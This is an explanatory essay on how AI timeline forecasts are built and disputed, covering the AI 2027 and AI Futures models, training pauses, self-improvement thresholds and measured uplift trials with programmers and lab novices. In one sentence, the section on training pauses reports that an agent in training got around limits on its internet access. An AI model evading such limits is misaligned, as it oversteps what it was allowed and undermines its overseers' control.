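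If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time can never exceed T/a, which here is 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting value. If AI systems had started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, they would still reach ten years in just under 45 months, only eight months later. With equal doublings, the lower start would add more than 13 years. Choosing the 10% curve therefore largely determines the forecast date, and measurements of current ability can do little to change it.

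The authors had two reasons to expect each doubling to take less time than the last. They thought that moving from week-long to year-long tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from hour-long to week-long ones. They also expected AI systems to eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. If the time horizon is the task length beyond which people do better, it must then become infinite, which would never happen if every doubling took the same amount of time.

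However, METR scores AI systems on whether they succeed, regardless of whether a person would have done better. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so even a superhuman system could have a finite horizon under METR's definition. The AI 2027 team acknowledged this. Neither argument gives a reason to choose 10% over 3% or 20%.

The AI Futures Model has a corresponding parameter, which it applies to growth in effective compute instead of calendar time. Kwa found that changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The effect depends on the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, replacing successively shorter doublings with equal ones delayed the forecast by five years, to 2034. Equal doublings combined with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

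The parameter could affect a forecast of transformative AI in the same way. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone would give transformative AI a 50% chance by the end of 2035 if horizon doublings get shorter and 10% if they don't. If they think shorter doublings have a 50% chance, their overall forecast is 30%. Raising that chance to 75% gives 40%, and lowering it to 25% gives 20%. Either change would move the forecast by ten percentage points without any new evidence about what AI systems can do.

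### The 2025 dispute

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the AI 2027 model's code and published a long critique. One objection was that the model's accelerating curve was arbitrary. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched it about equally well. But by 2030 one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. With only 11 data points, it was hardly possible to tell which curve was better.

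Titotal also objected that the model treated the 10% as certain. Most other inputs varied between simulations, but whenever the model used the accelerating curve, each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the last. The published range of dates therefore left out uncertainty about one of the inputs that affected it most.

Checks against past data were scarce too. The model had an equation for how much AI was speeding up research, and titotal ran it backwards to 2022. It gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down then. Jurkovic himself estimated that chatbots and coding assistants made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. The other version of the AI 2027 model was described as fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, but its simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

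Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they would have liked more validation but could not get it for every important factor, and that they preferred making a best guess about a factor to ignoring it. This is reasonable, because leaving a factor out is also a guess. A model with no term for self-improvement sets the effect of self-improvement to zero, and few people who follow AI research believe that. Lifland and Kokotajlo also argued that forecasters should publish even flawed models so that others can see and criticise the guesses, as titotal had done.

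Their defence justifies including the factor better than it justifies how they included it. If nobody knows how much shorter each doubling will be, a model can draw the percentage from a range, and its dates will spread out accordingly. Lifland had already made this change in an update posted online shortly before the critique. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the shape of the curve was still fairly arbitrary, though they found titotal's alternative less plausible.

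They conceded several other points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They dropped an argument for shorter doublings that relied on AI companies releasing models sooner after training, after titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was. They also accepted that a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not represent a typical run of the model, and promised to make clear that their "exponential" case still accelerated once AI began to help with research. In the discussion that followed, Lifland said he had tried not to choose parameters to fit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

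The original reply was that titotal's arguments would not change the authors' median much, but Lifland later edited it to say that they might. Then, in July 2025, he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. By AGI he means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, attribute the move to corrections to the model and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down.

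### Why the newer model gave a later date

With median inputs, the simpler AI 2027 model predicted the superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got shorter and in September 2028 if they didn't. The AI Futures Model, with Lifland's median inputs, predicts December 2031, three to five years later. Kokotajlo and colleagues break down the gap of about five years, which they consider the fairer comparison because both models then assume that doublings get shorter.

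| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| Compute and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| New estimates for other parameters, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |

The two-year item came partly from a model error. The AI 2027 model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would also permanently grow twice as fast. In the equation for S, this means setting β to zero, so that ideas never get harder to find. The assumption was unintentional and exaggerated the effect of self-improvement.

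The rest of the two years came from how much AI systems help before they reach the milestone. The AI 2027 model assumed that an AI halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a superhuman coder made research nine times as fast, an AI halfway there would make it three times as fast. The newer model gives much lower speed-ups before the milestone. About half of this difference came from a bug, and the other half from a more optimistic choice of method. Titotal had criticised the same part of the model six months earlier.

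The authors say that improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did. They attribute only 0.6 years of the five-year change to the 80% horizon having grown more slowly than they had expected. In April 2026, their median dates for the automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, this time largely because of new data.

Several newspapers reported the December forecast as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. Lifland and colleagues object that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median, and that some articles compared it with the new model's median output. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when AI 2027 came out and the end of 2030 by January 2026, while Lifland's had moved from 2031 to 2035. They also adjust their own forecasts for errors they suspect but cannot identify, so those forecasts never simply matched the model's output.

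### Can newer data settle the question?

METR's longest tasks take people roughly 16 hours. In the worked example, AI systems reach a 16-hour horizon after 27 months if every doubling takes the same time, and after 21 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Reaching a ten-year horizon then takes another 46 months in the first case and 16 in the second. So the tests stop just before the difference between the two curves becomes large.

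A six-month difference might still be visible if the initial doubling time were known. But AI 2027 gave it an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, and a constant doubling time of 3.5 months would also reach 16 hours after 21 months. Until then, the constant and accelerating paths never differ by much more than two months. That difference would be hard to detect, because AI systems come out at irregular intervals and METR can estimate their horizons only roughly. Beyond 16 hours, however, the constant path would take another 36 months to reach ten years, more than twice as long as the accelerating path.

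Faster growth would not settle the question either, because it can have other causes. The horizon has grown faster since 2024, which could mean that doublings are getting shorter. Kokotajlo leaned against this reading in December because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones where nobody expects this kind of acceleration. The expansion of reinforcement learning could explain both speedups.

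METR could add longer tasks, but the cost of building them and paying skilled people to complete them rises steeply with their length. Kokotajlo worried that METR might have nearly given up measuring horizons by 2027, when the measurements could matter most. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is "too poorly defined" to determine the parameter at all.

By August 2026 the authors were calling the method's weaknesses "huge". They now give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

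The uplift an automated coder will need matters less here than the equivalent requirement does with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median figure in the full model, adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters much more. Reaching the requirement would take 44 months from a starting uplift of 1.04, the low end of METR's results, but 13 months from 4, the figure in Anthropic's staff survey. This helps forecasters because people can measure today's uplift, unlike the uplift an automated coder will need.

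The doubling time of uplift is less secure. According to surveys of Anthropic staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo and his co-authors corrected this to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually far ahead of the company's previous trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5, partly out of respect for other researchers who felt progress was slower. He and his co-authors also expect some acceleration in uplift, so the shape of the curve still matters, though they think it matters much less than it did.

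Lifland and colleagues also tried a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level they guess it will have when the automated coder arrives. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and each method feeds into the same underlying model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did see the result of the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift parameters.

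## Why can a guessed effect be wrong in either direction?

Both sides in the dispute over the AI 2027 model accepted that AI help with research brings full automation of coding closer, but they disagreed about how much. For some other factors, forecasters can't be sure even of the direction. When the direction is clear, the date they predict can still be too early or too late, depending on what they leave out or count twice.

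### Pauses in training

Two leading developers paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access.

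A pause most obviously delays transformative AI, but some of its other effects may speed it up. Researchers can use the time to design better experiments. Rivals that keep training can catch up, and a leader with rivals close behind may hurry more afterwards. Governments may respond with lasting restrictions, while investors may conclude that the technology is powerful and pay for more chips. Nobody has measured how strong any of these effects is.

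Anthropic kept making progress around the time of its partial pause. METR examined the company's research from August to October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down while METR was still at work. The pause may still have slowed Anthropic's progress, but we can't tell without knowing how fast the company would have moved otherwise.

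An invented example shows how much the side effects of a longer halt could matter. Suppose transformative AI needs 100 times today's effective compute. Software efficiency triples each year, and hardware grows 2.6-fold, the rate that METR's simpler model assumes until 2029. Together they multiply effective compute by 7.8 a year, so reaching the target takes log 100/log 7.8 years, or about 2.2 years. Now suppose developers stop all software progress for a year while their stock of chips keeps growing. They lose one threefold improvement, which at the normal combined pace delays the target by log 3/log 7.8 years, or about six months.

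| What happens (invented example) | Years to the target | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 2.2 | none |
| Software stops for a year | 2.8 | half a year later |
| Software stops for a year, and hardware growth falls to 1.3-fold for good | 4.2 | about two years later |
| Software stops for a year, and hardware growth rises to 5-fold for good | 2.1 | almost two months earlier |
| Training stops for a year, but researchers keep finding improvements and apply them all afterwards | 2.2 | none |

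Most of the two-year delay comes from the lasting drop in hardware growth, which might happen if investors lost confidence or governments restricted data centres. The halt would bring the target closer only if hardware growth rose above about 4.2-fold a year. A jump of that size looks unlikely, so in this example a delay is the better guess. The length of the delay is less certain, because even the half-year figure depends on how fast software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of that rate from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. At 10-fold, the developers lose more by stopping, and the delay grows from six months to eight and a half.

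An odds multiplier is especially hard to estimate when effects oppose each other, because a moderate error in one of them can change the direction of the total. In the invented forecast of 30% by the end of 2035, if the direct effect of a halt halves the odds and the response of rivals multiplies them by 1.5, the odds fall by a quarter and the probability drops to 24%. If the direct effect only multiplies the odds by 0.8, the same response raises the probability to 34%.

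The calculation with the 100-fold target also assumes that software and hardware improve independently. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues that found algorithmic progress has so far helped mostly at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only if developers have enough compute to use them. A lasting chip shortage would then slow software progress too, and the two-year delay in the table would be too short.

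But Cunningham and colleagues give another possible reason for the same finding. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large amounts of compute because they expected to have plenty of it. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that need less compute. A shortage would then have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

Chip export controls are one example. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which reduces the compute that Chinese developers can buy but gives them a reason to use it more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed with slower connections between chips to comply with the export rules. DeepSeek's engineers wrote custom code to work around those connections. That same year, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng,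 told an interviewer that its problem was the chip embargo, not money. DeepSeek therefore experienced both effects, and nobody can observe what it would have done with unrestricted access to chips.

More general measurements don't settle the matter either. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute with labour was inconclusive. Anyone who thinks controls speed up AI has to believe that faster software progress would more than offset slower hardware growth. If controls cut hardware growth from 2.6-fold to 1.3-fold a year, software would have to improve 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold just to keep effective compute growing at the old rate.

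### The threshold in self-improvement

Forecasters agree that recursive self-improvement would speed up AI progress, but they don't know whether the speed-up would keep growing or fade as ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI capability takes six months to double at first. Five doublings would take about 17 months if each took 0.7 times as long as the last, but about 45 months if each took 1.2 times as long.

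| Each doubling takes | Months for 5 doublings | Months for 10 | Months for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.95 times as long | 27 | 48 | 77 |
| the same time | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 1.05 times as long | 33 | 75 | 198 |
| 1.2 times as long | 45 | 156 | 1,120 |

Near the threshold, a wrong guess is hard to detect from the first few doublings. Someone who guesses 0.95 when the true value is 1.05 will be off by only six months after five doublings, but after twenty doublings they will be off by ten years.

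Simulations in the AI Futures Model include both fast and slow transitions from the automated coder to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that with Lifland's inputs, 26% of simulations make this transition within a year and another 17% within three years. The remaining 57% take longer, and in some of them self-improvement stalls until developers add more compute. Lifland's own forecast is faster, giving a 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder, compared with 43% in his simulations. He thought the model left out several things that would speed up this stage, such as AI systems improving chip production. He also expected that correcting undiscovered mistakes in the model would make its forecast slower, but he gave this less weight.

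Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out which side of the threshold AI research is on at present. They call the fast side "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that progress keeps speeding up even if developers add no more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(growth of software efficiency / growth of research effort) × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points of capability gained from better software) > 1.

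They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the first quantity is 1, and researchers must double their effort for each doubling of software efficiency to keep up the pace. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. AI research therefore reaches the threshold if 4.5 extra points double research effort, which requires each point to increase it by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

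Nobody has measured this percentage directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, which is less than the 100% the threshold requires.

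The 9% is probably too high, because the staff may have overestimated their gains and faster engineers don't speed up research in proportion. With the 1.4-fold to 2-fold gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the same calculation gives only 2% to 4% per point. However, these are averages over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the percentage has been rising.

The 15% is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast software has been improving. If software efficiency grows 10-fold a year, the highest estimate they cite, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster while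 software growth stayed the same, the threshold would rise again. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team called their parameter estimates "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong as it is now. The formula used by Cunningham and colleagues would give a gap of that size if AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since February 2025. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. The company's models completed 80% of tasks without human help only when the tasks would take a person roughly 15 minutes, whereas benchmark results had suggested they could reach that rate on tasks of about four hours. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*,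 Naam argues that running many copies of an AI system in parallel helps surprisingly little with harder problems.

One of Naam's arguments has since lost force. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Noahpinion, the blog that carried his essays, summarises it as the claim that AI progress has shown no sign of accelerating. METR's assessment two months later, which included Anthropic's unreleased models, found an acceleration. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

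These figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

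Even a confirmed doubling of the pace wouldn't show that AI research had crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a number similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later rounds of development, and below 1 the effect dies away. Progress can still be fast when the number is below 1. For example, if an AI tool made every researcher twice as fast and then never improved, progress would speed up once and stop accelerating. The number can also pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, as the first column of the table suggests.

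A forecaster who models only software can misplace the threshold for explosive growth. There is also an economic loop, in which AI companies earn money from better systems and spend it on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that this loop adds to the technological one. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. A forecaster who left out the economic loop would underestimate the chance of such an outcome.

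Leaving out delays has the opposite effect. In the row where each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, capability becomes infinite after 20 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that modellers have neglected the time each pass through the loop takes. Suppose developers need at least two months to train and test each new system, so no doubling can take less. Ten doublings then take 27 months instead of 19. Capability still grows very fast but never becomes infinite.

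### Factors already in the trend

Forecasters often extrapolate a trend and then adjust the result for a particular factor. If that factor has already affected the trend, they count it twice. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who extrapolates the faster recent trend and then moves the forecast date earlier to account for reasoning models counts their effect twice.

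Forecasters can easily count AI's help with research twice because it is already under way. Suppose a milestone was four years off at Anthropic's pace before October 2025. At 1.9 times that pace, it is 2.1 years off. A forecaster who multiplies the current pace by another 1.9 to allow for AI help gets 1.1 years. The current pace already includes all the help AI gives today, so the forecaster should add only help beyond that.

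The same mistake is easy to make with a growth rate taken from someone else's model. In METR's simpler model, software efficiency is growing 5-fold a year at the start of 2026, when AI can do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks. The 5-fold rate already includes the effect of that automation, and the model adds only the effect of further automation. Suppose AI was making software progress 1.5 times as fast then. Without AI, software would have improved about 2.9-fold a year. Applying the 1.5 to the 5-fold rate would give 11-fold, far above any rate in the model for 2026.

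Using an older trend can cause the opposite error. AI systems did little AI research before 2025, so a trend fitted to the years from 2019 to 2024 includes almost none of their help. A forecaster who assumes the trend already includes that help will predict too late a date. Obstacles can also be counted twice. The compute used in AI training kept growing through the COVID-19 pandemic and the chip shortage that followed, so the trend already includes whatever delays they caused. Subtracting the usual allowance for pandemics and supply problems from that trend also makes the forecast date too late.

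To avoid both errors, forecasters need to know how much of the trend a factor accounts for, which is often unclear. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Lorica notes that METR thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, adds that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration would be a return to normal, unrelated to AI help. Given these and other doubts, METR put the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3.

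Whether AI progress seems to have accelerated can depend on the index used to measure it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared two versions of the capabilities index for Anthropic's Mythos model. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend in Epoch's version, but in Anthropic's version it appeared to represent about six months of progress in only two. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other tasks that AI systems carry out on their own. If so, a forecaster who starts from Epoch's trend may need to add some of the effect of AI help that a forecaster using Anthropic's trend should leave out.

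Evidence can be counted twice in much the same way. The AI Futures Project and several other forecasters shortened their timelines after METR published its assessment. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, when the companies themselves described how fast they were moving. METR's independent judgement adds some evidence, but METR used Anthropic's benchmark scores and interviewed its staff. Anyone who had already shortened their timelines because of Anthropic's own statements would therefore be counting some evidence twice if they shortened them by the full amount again.

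### Multiplying many steps

Another way to forecast an event is to list the steps that must all happen first, give each a probability and multiply. A small error in each step becomes a large one in the result. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, while ten at 70% give 2.8% and ten at 80% give 10.7%. A forecaster who says 60% for every step when the right figure is 70% ends up too low by a factor of almost five.

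Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay that forecasts AI able to do nearly any human task for no more than human wages. They gave a 60% chance that researchers would find the necessary algorithms in time, a 40% chance that AI systems would be able to learn faster than people do, and a 16% chance that running them would cost less than $25 an hour. These three multiply to 3.8%. The remaining steps, which include building cheap robots, making enough chips and avoiding serious disruption by war or regulation, bring the total down to 0.4%. When a critic questioned the 60%, they replied that AI researchers have often been overconfident about the pace of progress, and that much easier problems than AGI were taking more than twenty years.

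Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. People find it difficult to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose AGI is either easy to build, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or hard, in which case each has a 30% chance. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely gives each step 60% on its own, and gets 0.6% by multiplying. But if AGI is easy, there is a 35% chance that all ten steps succeed, and if it is hard, they almost never do. The correct answer is therefore half of 35%, or about 17%.

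The forecaster could also reach 17% by multiplying probabilities that take earlier successes into account. Each success is evidence that AGI is easy, so the forecaster should give the second step 75%, the third 84% and the fourth 88%, with later steps approaching 90%. The probabilities should rise along the chain unless the steps themselves get harder.

Critics suspected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had missed this kind of dependence. They replied that their probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. They would have given some of the later steps far lower probabilities on their own, because they expected progress towards AGI to speed those steps up a great deal. This answers the charge that they multiplied the wrong kind of number. But they must have thought cheap operation very unlikely to begin with, since they gave it only a 16% chance even assuming that researchers had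 already found the algorithms and a fast way of training.

The authors also said that their total was low because they were uncertain about the individual steps, and that a critic who expected AGI by 2043 was more confident than they were. But the forecaster in the invented example is just as uncertain about each step on its own and should still say 17%. Uncertainty about many steps makes the total probability tiny only if the steps are largely independent, or if the later ones remain doubtful even after the earlier ones have succeeded.

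Alternative routes are a different problem, since they make a step less necessary. One critic argued that AI systems need not learn physical work before they matter, because systems good at research could speed up AI progress and solve the physical tasks later. He also doubted that learning time was an obstacle, because developers can train thousands of copies of a system in parallel. Suppose each of ten steps has a 60% chance of success, and whenever one fails there is a 50% chance of getting round it. The chance of getting past each step is then 80%, and the chance of getting past all ten rises from 0.6% to 10.7%.

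Sanders and Allyn-Feuer answered that parallel training works well only where a computer can easily simulate the task and judge the result, as with the board game Go. They pointed to self-driving cars, which companies have had to test with human supervisors over millions of miles on real roads. But they accepted that AI systems might first become excellent at AI research and then learn other tasks quickly, and they were open to raising the 40%.

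Even without an alternative route, a list of separate steps can hide how success in one area makes up for weakness in another. If algorithms turn out to be much better than the brain's, developers need less computing power for the same work, and cheap operation becomes easier. The same critic compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above its average. If the quantities are independent and symmetric about their averages, the answer is 50%, but requiring all five to be above average would give 1 in 32, or 3%. The authors replied that their conditional probabilities dealt with this too. That is true only if their 16% for operating costs allows for algorithms far better than necessary, and they did say that they expected AI to surpass the brain in many ways.

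All these problems make a product too low, but a missing step makes it too high. If a forecaster lists ten steps at 80% each and overlooks two more at 70% each, the correct probability is 5.3%, about half the 10.7% that the list gives. Shorter lists can have the same error. Anyone who forecasts transformative AI only from the date when enough compute becomes available in effect assigns a probability of 100% to every other requirement.

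The essay's total is less sensitive to the first three probabilities than the debate about them might suggest. Raising the chance of fast learning from 40% to 80% and the chance of cheap operation from 16% to 60% brings the total to only 3%. Even if algorithms, fast learning and cheap operation were all certain, the remaining steps would limit it to about 10%. Someone who thinks AGI by 2043 is more likely than not therefore has to argue that the other steps are much more probable than the authors thought, or that AGI could arrive without some of them.

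## What happened when guessed effects were later measured?

Nobody can yet check a guess about how fast AI research would go if AI systems did all of it. But researchers have measured how much AI helps programmers and laboratory novices, and in two randomised trials they collected forecasts before anyone knew the result. These trials show how well people guess the causal weight of something fairly new.

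### AI tools and experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial run for METR in early 2025 with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. Because they had defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't look more productive with AI just by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

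The programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and paid them more the closer their forecasts came to the result. The economists predicted a cut of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, so all three groups were wrong on average about the direction of the effect.

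The programmers predicted fairly well how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. They misjudged only the difference AI made, and months of using the tools didn't correct them. After the study, they still thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. They did each task only once, so they never saw how long the same task took both with AI and without it.

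The slowdown may be specific to this setting. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including unreliable AI output and the programmers' deep knowledge of large, complicated projects. They say their results are compatible with big speed-ups for people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut task times by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the newcomers (15% shorter to 9% longer). Kokotajlo's estimate of current coding uplift started from these two results, expressed as speed-ups of 1.2 and 1.04.

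METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Keen users of AI were less willing to join, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. In addition, between 30% and 50% of the programmers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a programmer's work and makes no difference to the rest, so that it saves 25% of the time overall. If the programmer holds back half of the tasks where AI helps, the experiment will measure a saving of only 17%.

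In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data to see whether programmers could tell which tasks AI would speed up most. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that programmers had some idea of where AI would help more, even though they were poor at guessing how much it would help, but the data are too noisy to be sure.

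The central estimate for the 16 programmers in the first trial was a 19% slowdown. For the ten of them who also took part in the second, it was an 18% speed-up. The original forecast of a 24% speed-up was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025 but falls well within the later interval. So a forecaster who replaced the guess with the measured slowdown might soon have been further from the truth than one who kept the guess.

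Surveys can keep up with new tools more easily, but they depend on the same kind of judgement that proved wrong in the first trial. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first trial measured a slowdown in spring 2025, though it studied different people and measured speed rather than value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, and METR suspects this is because they remembered earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains.

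### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI systems were outscoring experts on biology benchmarks. One OpenAI model did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such systems could help people with little laboratory experience do the physical work.

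In a randomized trial, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory with almost no guidance. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading language models. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. Five people succeeded in the internet-only group (6.6%) and four in the language-model group (5.2%).

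The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 77 people to forecast the results before they were known. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts). Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table converts these forecasts to odds multipliers.

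| | Success with internet only | Success with language models | Implied odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Measured | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and virologists were furthest off. But the virologists' medians imply the smallest odds multiplier, so they came closest of the groups in the table on the causal weight. They greatly overestimated how well novices would do in general, and apparently thought the AI had less to add.

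The trial is also weaker evidence against a real effect than the two percentages suggest, because only nine people finished. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters' medians imply a ratio of about 2.3, which is inside that interval. But the trial does contradict the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, which would have meant about a dozen extra successes among the 77 people with language models.

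Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, an analysis they chose after the fact. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Assembling DNA went less well because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

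A forecaster who relied on computer-based tests would have expected a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants and questions were different, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of moving into a laboratory. Still, even the low end of that interval is slightly above the top of the range for a typical laboratory task.

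The laboratory study's results, like those of the first programming trial, apply to the tools available in one summer. One of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. About 40% of participants with language models never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find out why an experiment had failed. More practised users might have gained more, and the organiser says it isn't yet clear whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect.

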